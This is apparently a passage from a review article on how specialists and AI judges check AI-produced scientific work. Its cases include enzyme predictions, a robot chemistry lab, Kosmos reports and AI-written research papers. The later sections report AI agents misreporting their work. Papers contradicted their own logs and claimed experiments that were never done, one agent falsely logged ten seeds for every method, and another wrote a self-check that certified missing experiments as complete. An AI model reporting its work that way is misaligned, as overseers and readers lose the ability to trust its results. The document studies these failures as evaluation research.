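The academics ranked GPT-5 last, while the AI judge ranked it first. The senior group's ratings were closer to the judge's, but had margins of error above 100 points. Huebscher and colleagues suspect that the academics had grown used to Gemini's style while editing and found GPT-5's terse, mathematical answers unfamiliar. They also suggest that checking technical details thoroughly took too long, which would explain why the academics' ratings differed more for images and references than for knowledge. Even so, the academics rated the edited answers lowest of the five for knowledge.

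The senior group was not a fully independent check on the judge, because its members were co-authors and had approved the rubrics. But removing the question-specific rubrics hardly changed the ratings of the top models, so the agreement probably doesn't come only from those rubrics. The judge also did not favour its own developer's model.

Removing the link check had a much larger effect, raising o3's rating from 1019 to 1321 and lowering the edited answers' rating from 945 to 749. About a quarter of o3's links were invented, so without the check, the judge was rewarding claims that had no real source. The check confirms only that a page exists, not that it supports the claim, and the judge failed to open as many as half of the sources.

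In one disputed case, the senior academics preferred a model's answer about climate-risk data because it was clearer. The judge preferred the edited answer because the model's answer treated the uncertainties superficially and cited invalid references for two important frameworks. The judge was applying the rubric's requirement to discuss uncertainty, which the senior academics had approved but apparently gave less weight when they compared the answers themselves.

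Seventeen volunteers who run public workshops on climate change also edited some answers. The academics rated these answers at 1048 and their own group's at 1013, which means they would prefer the volunteers' answer about 55% of the time. The volunteers were not typical lay readers, as nine had doctorates and ten had written or co-written a scientific paper. They also searched for more evidence and used the AI assistant more than the academics did, but they were worse at telling good answers from bad ones when grading other people's work. Huebscher and colleagues attribute this to the volunteers' shallower knowledge of the subject, which effort and AI help could offset more easily when writing an answer than when judging one.

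## AI discoveries in biology and materials checked by specialists

The academics who graded climate answers could compare them with established knowledge in their field. A claimed discovery has no known answer to compare it with, so specialists have to test it against related evidence, such as earlier experiments, the limits of a measuring technique, or work that colleagues have not yet published.

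### Enzyme functions predicted by a neural network

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Biologists label each reaction with a four-part EC number. The first part gives the broad type of reaction, and the last part is the most specific, often identifying the substance the enzyme acts on. Even in *Escherichia coli*, one of the most closely studied bacteria, about a quarter of the proteins have no precisely known function.

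The 2023 paper *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* introduced DeepECtransformer, a neural network that predicts EC numbers from a protein's amino acid sequence. Its developers ran it on 1,569 poorly understood *E. coli* proteins, and it assigned EC numbers to 464 of them. They tested three of the predictions in the laboratory, and all three proteins carried out the predicted reaction.

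Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, a microbiologist at the University of Florida, then checked the predictions with five colleagues. According to *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (2025), a single error prompted them to examine the rest. In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (2025), de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues checked 453 predictions one at a time, using protein databases and literature searches.

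| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but already in UniProt, the main protein database | 136 |
| Correct, but vaguer than the existing entry or label | 27 |
| Correct, and supported by publications that UniProt had missed | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Same label repeated implausibly across proteins | 126 |
| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 |

In total, 37% of the predictions were correct and 54% conflicted with the evidence. Almost none of the correct ones were new. Of the 136 that were already in UniProt, 121 had the same EC number there, and 87% of those numbers were in the version of the database that supplied the training data. The other 16 or so were added later, so the network may have predicted them without having seen them in training.

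*E. coli* has 29 known histidine kinases, enzymes that help it sense its surroundings, so repeating that label can be correct. But the network gave it to 12 more proteins, none of which resembled a histidine kinase, and experiments had already shown that eight of them had other functions. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues think the network defaulted to labels that were common in its training data.

Specialists used indirect evidence to contradict some of the network's predictions. The network predicted that one *E. coli* protein makes mycothiol, but the bacterium does not produce mycothiol and lacks the other genes needed to make it. It predicted that another protein, YrhB, performs a reaction that biologists had already traced to a different enzyme, QueD. When researchers disabled the gene for QueD, the reaction stopped. It should have continued if YrhB could also perform it in the cell.

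### The case of *yciO*

The protein made by the gene *yciO* was one of the three that had passed a laboratory test. The network predicted that it does the same job as the enzyme TsaC, which performs the first step in a chemical change to transfer RNA. Transfer RNA brings amino acids to the cell's protein-making machinery.

The prediction looked reasonable because YciO and TsaC belong to the same protein family, and YciO has most of the amino acids that catalyze TsaC's reaction. YciO also produced the expected substance in the test tube.

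YciO made only 0.14 nanomoles of product per litre per minute. An earlier study of TsaC, using the same enzyme concentration and similar conditions, had measured 2.8 micromoles, a rate about 20,000 times as high. The difference suggested that YciO was missing a partner or normally acts on something else.

Experiments in living cells gave stronger evidence against the prediction. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues cite two studies as showing that YciO does not perform TsaC's function in the cell. One of them is the 2009 study that identified that function, published 14 years before the prediction.

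Two other clues suggest what YciO might do instead. It has a large positively charged patch on its surface, which TsaC lacks and which probably binds RNA. In many species, its gene also sits beside one for an enzyme that trims ribosomal RNA, part of the protein-making machinery, and bacterial genes that work together are often neighbours. YciO's real function remains unknown, and its weak activity in the test tube may be left over from an ancestor it shares with TsaC.

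The test-tube result was correct, but the conclusion about the cell did not follow from it. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues also assessed the predictions for the other two proteins tested in 2023. They judged one correct and the other uncertain, again because that protein's role in the cell was unclear.

### What automated checks could have caught

The network had done well on automated tests overall, but those tests did not cover these particular predictions. Developers score such tools on enzymes whose functions are already known, and high scores there may not carry over to unfamiliar proteins. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues collected comparisons in which several tools did well on well-studied enzyme families but poorly on enzymes absent from any training set. Developers could not use any of these benchmarks to check a prediction about a protein of unknown function.

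Simple programs could still have caught many of the problems by removing every prediction that was already in the training data and flagging labels that appeared suspiciously often. Checking against known chemical pathways might have ruled out the mycothiol prediction.

The researchers also measured which amino acids had most influenced the network's choices. A few positions stood out in correct predictions, often ones known to matter for the enzyme's function, while hardly any stood out in wrong predictions. This difference might be a useful warning sign, but the published profiles are averages over groups of proteins, so they don't show how often the warning would be right for individual predictions.

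### New compounds from a robot laboratory

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders with little human help. Software picks a recipe, robots mix and heat the ingredients, and more software analyzes the product and selects what to try next. In November 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 novel compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. They chose the targets using calculations by Google DeepMind and the Materials Project, a public database of computed materials.

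Chemists at Princeton University and University College London disputed the result in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), arguing that many of the products were probably known materials that the software had misidentified. In their preprint, which counts 43 claimed materials, they concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new ones.

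The disagreement is largely about disorder. The atomic positions in a crystal form a pattern that repeats in every direction. Each position always holds the same element in an ordered crystal, while in a disordered one, two or more elements share a set of positions more or less at random.

An alloy with three copper atoms for every gold atom can be ordered or disordered. In the ordered form, gold sits at the corners of each small cube in the repeating pattern and copper sits at the centres of the faces. Above about 390°C the atoms mix, and each position has a three-quarters chance of holding copper and a one-quarter chance of holding gold. Both forms have the same composition, but a list of materials would describe their structures differently.

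Chemists usually tell such structures apart by powder X-ray diffraction. They direct X-rays at a powder and plot the intensity of the X-rays that come out at each angle. The positions of the peaks in this plot depend on the spacing of the atoms, and their heights depend on which elements are where. The ordered and disordered alloys share their main peaks, but the ordered one has extra peaks because its corners and faces hold different elements. If the two elements scatter X-rays about equally, the extra peaks can be too faint to notice.

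The A-Lab's targets were all ordered compounds, because they came from calculations that give every atom a definite position. Modelling a random mixture takes much more computing. After each experiment, software looked for the predicted structure in the measured pattern and adjusted the structure's details to match the calculated peaks to the measured ones as closely as possible. A disordered version of the same compound would match most of the peaks, so software that did not test for disorder could report success.

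Heat makes this mistake more likely. The calculations estimate which structure is most stable at absolute zero, but the A-Lab heats its powders in furnaces, where similar elements tend to mix. A solid-state chemist would want to see the extra peaks before accepting a structure that assigns two such elements to separate positions.

Leeman and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were likely to be known disordered versions of the predicted ordered compounds. This is uncertain because a powder pattern with faint or missing peaks may not show whether a compound is ordered or disordered. Neutron measurements can sometimes distinguish elements that appear nearly identical in X-ray measurements.

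In this case the result had passed an automated check, in which the laboratory's own software analyzed the patterns and counted the successes. The specialists examined the same patterns and rejected the software's analysis, so this case compares experts with automation more closely than the enzyme case does. But the software was part of the system that produced the result, so it was hardly an independent evaluator. People had also approved the result, including the developers, who are materials scientists, and the journal's reviewers.

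Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of the A-Lab team, replied publicly that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better. This is a reasonable defence of the robotics, because making a chosen compound without human help is useful even if someone has made it before, but it does not address the objection that the compounds were not new. One copy of the developers' article describes the synthesis of "novel inorganic materials", while another leaves out "novel".

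### An audit of Kosmos reports

DeepECtransformer produced labels and the A-Lab produced powders, but newer systems also explain what their results mean, and some write follow-up papers. Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal and spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and proposing hypotheses. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. It then writes three or four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it.

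Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had scientists check 102 statements from three of these reports. Without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited, the scientists redid the analysis or searched the literature, then marked each statement as supported or refuted.

| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Number implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
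| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Interpretations, which combine results from data and literature, were the least accurate type of statement. There were only 19, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths, but the gap between interpretation and data analysis is probably too large to be chance. The risk of error also grows when a conclusion relies on several statements. If it needed one of each of the three types, and errors were independent, all three would be right only about 41% of the time.

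Hiding Kosmos's code and sources stopped the scientists from simply following its reasoning. But it may also have made some verdicts too harsh, because two competent analysts can make different choices and get different results. Kosmos's developers chose the three reports, which they described as representative.

In a study of heart disease, Kosmos drew a doubtful interpretation from sound data analysis. It used genetic data to look for proteins that affect scarring of the heart muscle and identified 32, of which a separate human analysis also found 31. Both analyses ranked the protein SOD2 first and found that higher levels of it may reduce scarring. Kosmos then proposed that a genetic variant disrupts a site where miR-222, a small RNA molecule, attaches and regulates SOD2. Current databases list no predicted miR-222 site at that location. The rest of the explanation is plausible because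 miR-222 does regulate SOD2, so a reader without access to those databases would have little reason to doubt the proposed mechanism.

Checking one conclusion from the AI system Kosmos required knowing what the data could show. Kosmos analyzed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and concluded that the brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, not making more from scratch. But the dataset recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment. Ruling out new production would require measurements over time, so Mitchener and colleagues say that this part of the conclusion is not definitive.

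### Significant results that don't matter

The developers also acknowledge that Kosmos tends to pursue findings that are statistically significant but scientifically unimportant. A low p-value doesn't mean that an effect is large enough to matter. If two groups contain 100,000 cells each and their means differ by one-hundredth of a standard deviation, hardly any biologist would care about the difference, but its p-value would be about 0.025, which most journals would count as significant.

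When Kosmos compared the wiring of nerve cells in several species, the rescaled measurements fell on a single curve, as a human team had found. Kosmos then ran a statistical test on each pair of datasets and wrongly concluded that the distributions were different. The test probably detected differences too small to matter, which can happen with large datasets.

The audit could not measure this fault, because a true statement about a trivial effect counts as supported. Collaborating scientists rated the importance of Kosmos's findings separately. They reported that longer runs produced more valuable findings, and that a full run did work that would have taken them about six months. These favourable estimates come from people involved in the project, and they do not show how much unimportant material a reader must sort through.

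The audit also did not compare the scientists with an automated evaluator. Kosmos attaches a source to every statement, which makes checking easier, but someone still has to confirm that the source supports the statement.

### A CRISPR-like system that another team already knew

Three of the seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues highlight repeated findings from preprints or unpublished manuscripts that Kosmos had not accessed. The developers could recognise the overlap in the work on cooled mouse brains because they were collaborating with the researchers who had done the original study. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a discovery in September 2026 without knowing that another group had been working on the same thing.

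Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a search through DNA for unfamiliar protein families. About 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), the agents identified 3,500 candidate systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and narrowed these to 20 for further study.

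One system, found in viruses that infect bacteria, has a reverse transcriptase beside a series of repeated DNA sequences. Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as odd repeats and later turned into a gene-editing tool.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who worked on these enzymes at the University of Copenhagen, objected that ART was "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work, according to Hunt's CNN story, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary of the press coverage, *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), adds that Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022 and that the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had nicknamed the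 enzymes "jumbotrons", after the unusually large viruses that carry them.

The team had also used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on those conversations. He did not accuse the company of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that its scientists had given the search more guidance than they suggested. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART.

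Both sides could be right. Two groups can find the same pattern independently, particularly in public data, and the coverage contains no evidence that information passed between them. Anthropic's claim that nobody had published ART is compatible with Mestre's claim that his team already knew about it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many researchers knew of such systems. But the word "discovered" suggests more than the lack of a match in a literature search.

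Accounts of how independently Claude worked also differ. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's announcement describes its scientists' role as only the initial prompt and the laboratory work, but the company's technical report describes a second phase in which the scientists directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

Other biologists objected to calling ART a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports one biologist's argument that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Anthropic does not know what ART does, and its technical report acknowledges that the team had not shown that the reverse transcriptase is active. The DNA pattern can be real even if its resemblance to CRISPR means little.

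The agents put ART forward after doing the initial search and filtering without human intervention. The coverage describes no separate automated test of whether the finding was new. Such a test could have shown that biologists already knew of the reverse transcriptase itself, as Anthropic acknowledges. But a search of publications could not have found the Copenhagen team's work, because the team had not published it. When such a search finds no match, it can't distinguish a system nobody knows about from one that several laboratories are studying but have not yet published.

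Claude had received some of the missing information in conversations with the Copenhagen team, but using private conversations to check whether other people's findings were new would have breached users' confidentiality. The usual alternative is to ask specialists, which works only if someone asks the right ones. Before the announcement, Anthropic showed its manuscript to Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing. Zhang called the finding "genuinely intriguing", but his published remarks do not mention the Copenhagen work.

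## AI-written papers judged by the scientists who posed the question

A scientist who poses a research question can often say in advance what a convincing answer must contain. Two projects from 2026 used this knowledge to judge whole papers written by AI agents. In one, scientists wrote their criteria beforehand and an AI judge applied them. In the other, scientists read and graded the finished papers themselves.

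### Fifteen research directions

*Into the Unknown* collected 15 research directions from ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories. The fields include quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and all the experiments run on computers. The scientists started from their own papers and proposed follow-ups that, to their knowledge, nobody had published. They listed the conditions a successful follow-up must meet.

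Each of nine agents attempted every direction, producing 135 papers in total. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and a full statement of the requirements. They could search the web and had no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the developers relaunched it and asked it to check whether its work was complete, for up to five rounds.

Each submission consisted of a paper, the code behind it and the logs of its experiments. It had to pass three gates:

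- integrity: the paper describes the work honestly, so that, for example, its numbers match the logs;
- completeness: the submission contains everything the task asked for, such as a plan written before the experiments;
- sufficiency: the results meet the scientist's standard for success.

A submission passed a gate only if it met all of the gate's criteria. The developers also report a looser version that requires 90% of them.

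### From a scientist's direction to a rubric

The scientists described their directions in two or three sentences. Claude Opus 5 expanded these into full task descriptions and rubrics, which the scientists then corrected line by line, making 112 edits.

One direction concerns instruments that automatically choose where to measure next. The method in the original paper estimates a quantity everywhere from measurements at a few points, and uses the uncertainty of those estimates to pick the next point. The paper gives two rules for doing this, SMART and gSMART. The scientist asked for a new rule that reconstructs a set of test functions faster than both. The table shows how some of the scientist's edits became criteria.

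| Draft | Scientist's change | What the judge checks |
|---|---|---|
| The new rule must win on a "vast majority" of five functions | It must win on at least four, matching the older rules' final accuracy with at most half the measurements | On each function, is the rule at least twice as efficient, with a clearly smaller error at most budgets? |
| The numerical settings must be the same for every function | They may differ, but a single procedure must choose them | Did one procedure choose them, and does the paper's account match the logs? |
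| The gpCAM software package provides SMART and gSMART | It provides only the underlying statistical tools, so the agent must build both rules on top of it | Are the comparisons genuine, and does the paper disclose any rewritten parts of gpCAM? |

Writing these criteria took knowledge of the field. An outsider would not know that gpCAM lacks the two rules, or that halving the number of measurements would be worthwhile. Checking whether the criteria are met takes much less knowledge, because the judge mostly has to compare numbers and files.

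The edits also corrected a coherent error in the draft of another direction, which extends a simulation of plasma waves on a chain of quantum bits. The original paper had only one bit excited at a time, and the scientist wanted agents to add an interaction between pairs of bits, known as a ZZ term. The draft told agents to simulate states with several excitations because the ZZ term "populates" them. But a ZZ term changes a state's energy depending on which bits are excited, and doesn't excite more bits. The scientist corrected the explanation in two places. The instruction was still right, because the term has different effects once several bits are excited.

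The scientist may have missed a consequence of this error. The edited text still requires logs showing population moving out of the single-excitation states, which a correct simulation might be unable to produce unless something else in the model created excitations.

### Results by gate and agent

The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers passed each gate. The figures in brackets are for the looser 90% version.

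| Agent | Integrity | Completeness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 (13) | 1 (8) | 0 (4) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 (9) | 0 (1) | 0 (3) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 (9) | 0 (4) | 0 (3) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 (0) | 0 (1) | 0 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 (0) | 0 (1) | 0 (0) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Kimi K3 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
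| GLM-5.3 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

Of the 135 papers, 114 failed on integrity. Only one, by GPT-6 Astra, was both honest and complete, and no paper met the scientist's full standard.

A paper had to meet every criterion to pass, so these results may understate the quality of the work. GPT-6 Astra met 98% of the integrity criteria and 84% of the criteria specific to each direction. The developers report no human-written follow-ups graded in the same way, so it is unclear how often a competent scientist would pass all three gates.

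### Faults in the record and faults against the scientist's standard

Comparing the papers with their code and logs revealed most of the integrity failures. Of the 114 failing papers, 90 did not match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work the agent had not completed. A patient programmer could find many of these faults without training in plasma physics.

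The criteria specific to each direction are more mixed. The most common failure, in 128 of the 135 submissions, was missing or inadequate files and records, which also takes no scientific knowledge to spot. Submissions also broke requirements about method (120), had inadequate analysis or explanation (104), and missed the scientist's targets (83). Anyone can check a result against a numerical target once a scientist has set it, but deciding whether an analysis explains a result takes more judgment.

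Claude Opus 4.8's attempt at the measurement problem had faults of both kinds. The agent stated in its log that every main method had run with ten random seeds on all five functions. This was false, because it had run one comparison method, which measures at evenly spaced points, only once. It did so because that method involves no randomness and would give the same result every time. The agent also acknowledged that it had not reached the scientist's speed target on even two functions, but it presented the result as a modest advance instead of trying another approach.

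The developers examined the working records of 64 submissions. Claude Opus 5 marked possible problems, and three of the developers checked them. In 58 submissions, the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments off its schedule and then wrote a program to confirm that all the experiments were finished. The program took its list of experiments from the same schedule, so it reported that 41 out of 41 were complete.

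### How closely the AI judge matched the scientists

GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could open each submission's files, graded every submission four times. A criterion counted as met only if at least three of the four runs agreed that it was. The scientists' expertise went into the criteria, but an AI model decided whether each paper met them.

The developers compared the judge with scientists by having both assess the same sample of papers. They gave scientists three anonymous papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that followed up on the scientists' own papers. The judge and the scientists always agreed on whether a paper had followed its direction. The table covers the other two questions, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

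| What the scientist criticized | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed | Agreed, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 125 | 104 | 78% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 55 | 35 | 48% |

If the scientists were right, the judge caught about four-fifths of the major weaknesses but only half of the shortcomings in quality and impact. About half of the missed quality criticisms had no matching criterion in the rubric. For the rest, the rubric covered the issue but the judge disagreed with the scientists.

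For example, one paper proposed a new method for modelling the forces between atoms. The scientist objected that it summarized earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The judge was confident that the paper did well on the two criteria covering this point, because it compared its method with several others. The scientist did not dispute that the paper made these comparisons, but the comparisons did not explain why the method took the form it did.

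This test treats the scientists' criticisms as correct, so it can't show where the scientists were wrong. It also doesn't measure false alarms, so a judge that failed every paper on every criterion would have agreed with every criticism the rubric covered. GPT-6 Astra, however, passed the three agents on 67% to 75% of the criteria specific to each direction.

The developers also tested the judge's consistency by having each model grade 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade in all four runs for 87% of submissions, compared with 58% for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude was slightly more consistent on individual criteria, but its inconsistencies more often changed whether a paper passed.

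### Real numbers with the wrong description

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined the numbers in these papers more closely. A reported number with no support might be invented, or it might be a real result that the agent attached to the wrong experiment. The judge's verdict that a paper failed on integrity does not show which of these happened.

They took 256 numbers from 18 submissions and looked for each one in the agent's own result files. Of these, 45 turned out to be settings or extraction errors instead of results. The other 211 fell into three groups:

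- 158 matched the result that the paper described;
- 47 appeared in the files, but only as something else;
- 6 had no source in the files.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were real values with the wrong description. The researchers put the share at 81% after adjusting for how they chose the sample. They deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace, so 53 out of 211 is not the overall error rate.

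One paper reported that its new method had a fidelity (how closely a quantum simulation matches the correct state) of 0.9992, but that value came from the older method it used for comparison. Another paper gave 0.045 as its method's error, but this was the standard deviation from a different experiment. A third reported that its method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57. The only 1.57 in the files was the time in seconds that one step took.

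These are coherent errors, because each number has a plausible size and fits its sentence. Knowledge of the field would not help much in finding them, because a specialist reading only the paper would have no reason to doubt a fidelity of 0.9992. Two members of the research team found them by working from the files. They labelled 48 of the numbers independently and gave the same label to 45 (kappa 0.89). Kappa was 0.75 before one of them revised four labels after a check against the written rules.

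#### Tracing numbers automatically

The simplest automated test is to search the files for the number. This test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because nearly all of them did appear somewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words attached to each matching value in the files:

score = shared words ÷ √(words in either place × words in the paper's context)

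If the paper's context has six words and the file's label has four, with three in common, there are seven different words in all. The score is 3 ÷ √(7 × 6), or 0.46. The program requires a score of at least 0.12.

It then repeats the search with up to ten false values close to the real one. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It certifies the number only if no false value scores as well as the real one. This guards against chance matches in files full of similar numbers.

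The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the three best matches for each number and asked whether the number was traceable. The table compares both methods with the human labels.

| | Traceable numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 78 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 150 | 19 |

Claude found almost all the traceable numbers but also accepted more than a third of the unsupported ones, all of them real values from the wrong source. The program accepted a smaller share of the unsupported numbers but missed half of the traceable ones. Most of the numbers it did not certify were traceable, so a failure to certify is a reason to recheck a number but not evidence of an error.

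#### What the judge checked

For each submission, the official judge had only two or three criteria about tracing numbers. The 99 papers that the program could process contain an average of 147 numbers each, so the judge could examine only a few headline results.

This may have favoured Claude Opus 5.5. The judge failed it on only 14% of the criteria about tracing numbers, compared with 39% to 58% for the six weakest agents. But the program certified just 14% of the model's numbers, about the same share as for those agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesise that the model's headline numbers were sound while many of the others were not. They read 14 of its uncertified numbers by hand and found that some were traceable and others appeared in no file. They did not compare the judge's verdicts with their labels number by number, so the study shows what the judge left unchecked, but not that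 it approved particular errors.

The AI-written papers failed 52% of the integrity criteria on whether the text matched the code, but only about 1% of those on whether the agent had typed in results instead of computing them. One paper listed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. The researchers conclude that agents typically did the work and then reported it inaccurately.

That is probably a fair description of the numbers, but it doesn't excuse the papers. It is still false to claim 400 rounds after running 320. The files also can't show whether an agent presented a single run's result as an average by accident or because that result looked better.

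### A judge that was also a contestant

GPT-6 Astra had the best results in *Into the Unknown*, and it was also the judge. AI judges sometimes favour their own writing, so its lead needs to be confirmed by independent evidence.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 use the same rubrics to regrade 30 submissions for integrity. The table shows the share of criteria that papers failed under each judge.

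| Papers by | GPT-6 Astra as judge | Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models (8) | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic models (13) | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight models (9) | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges put OpenAI's models first, even though Anthropic makes one of the judges. OpenAI's models also did best when checked by the number-tracing program, which uses no language model. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but at most 17% for any other agent. Although the GPT-6 Astra figure comes from only four papers, judge bias is unlikely to explain OpenAI's lead.

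The number of papers that pass is much less certain. Claude passed 12 of the 30 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra passed 6. Because a paper must meet every integrity criterion to pass, small differences between the judges can change the count a lot. Each submission has about 18 of these criteria, and a paper with a 95% chance of meeting each one would meet all 18 only about 40% of the time, if the chances were independent. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's own models, but with so few papers that could be chance. No scientist checked the verdicts on which the two judges disagreed, so nobody knows which judge was more accurate.

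### Shadow evaluations

The other project, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission, which Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation.

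One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because new data differ from the old. The detector had to work before anyone knew the right answers and exploit something specific to this type of model.

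Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on its own running costs and extra computing power for experiments. It searched the literature, repaired faults in its computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a rejection. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the detector paper 1, a strong rejection. Both complained of poorly justified experiments and unclear writing.

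Nguyen objected mainly to the detector paper's central conclusion. The agent had tried several signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". The agent also offered a simpler detector, which Nguyen identified as either a method published by Guillory and colleagues or part of one by Pouget and colleagues. He couldn't tell which, because the main text and an appendix described it differently. He already knew from his own work in the field that the signals the agent had tried do not work, so he learned little from that part of the paper, although it was correct.

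### The experts' objections and the AI reviews

The agents had received similar criticism while they were writing. Each could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. Kirgis and colleagues listed the experts' main objections alongside those in the agents' final self-reviews. The table paraphrases most of these objections.

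| Paper | Expert | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | The five traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
| Personality | Training on text typical of a trait and then counting words typical of it may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of the trait |
| Personality | Adjusting weights works no better than the rival method | The paper shows measurement but no clear control |
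| Personality | The training data are small and poorly justified | Training on a harmless tone and finding no harmful actions is almost true by definition |
| Personality | The writing hides what the agent did and found | One 40-line passage argues with imaginary reviewers |
| Detector | A few failed signals do not prove that none can work | Six failed statistics do not rule out an advantage |
| Detector | The method repeats published work | The method is off the shelf and mostly confirms what people expected |
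| Detector | The text is full of irrelevant engineering detail | The paper beats its own versions of rival methods, not the released code |

Some of these pairs are nearly identical, including the objections to the detector paper's central conclusion. Others match only loosely, such as the two comments on training data, which make different points. On originality, the AI reviewer recognized that the method was not new, but only Nguyen named the papers it came from. The last pair is more similar than it looks, because Nguyen also asks in the full review why the agent had rewritten a rival method whose code was public.

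Kirgis and colleagues chose these pairs to compare objections, and they don't count the objections that only one side raised. The table therefore shows that AI reviewers can find many of the faults that matter to specialists, but a detection rate can't be calculated from it. It also doesn't show whether the AI reviewer noticed the two conflicting descriptions of the detector.

The larger difference was in emphasis. The AI reviews listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave all the faults similar weight. They responded to fundamental criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their running-cost budget unspent. The AI reviews were also milder. The self-reviews mostly returned a "weak reject" and never recommended acceptance, but one of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited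 this recommendation in their final reports.

The repeated rejections do not show that the reviewers can tell good research from bad. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Testing whether the reviewers can tell the difference would require papers of varied quality, such as those written by people.

### How much two case studies can show

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. Each paper also received only one written review, and reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions. But even a borderline acceptance requires a score of 4, so a second reviewer would have had to disagree strongly to change either result.

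Bias is harder to rule out. Both reviewers knew an AI had written the paper, and both had spent months on their own answer to the same question. Africa said the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he added that he would leave this comment out of a real review. He may have marked the paper down partly for taking a different approach. The reviewers were also co-authors of the evaluation, and some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help.

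Several details suggest that bias did not decide the outcome. Africa gave the personality paper 3 out of 4 for originality and singled out one finding as significant. Nguyen praised the detector paper's honest account of its limitations. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them before review. The AI reviewers, which had no competing paper to defend, objected to the same central weaknesses.

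Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same problems, though they report no expert grade for that paper. GPT-5.6 Sol did better in one respect, because it tested its ideas on real data that had changed over time or between places, while Claude had relied mostly on artificial changes.

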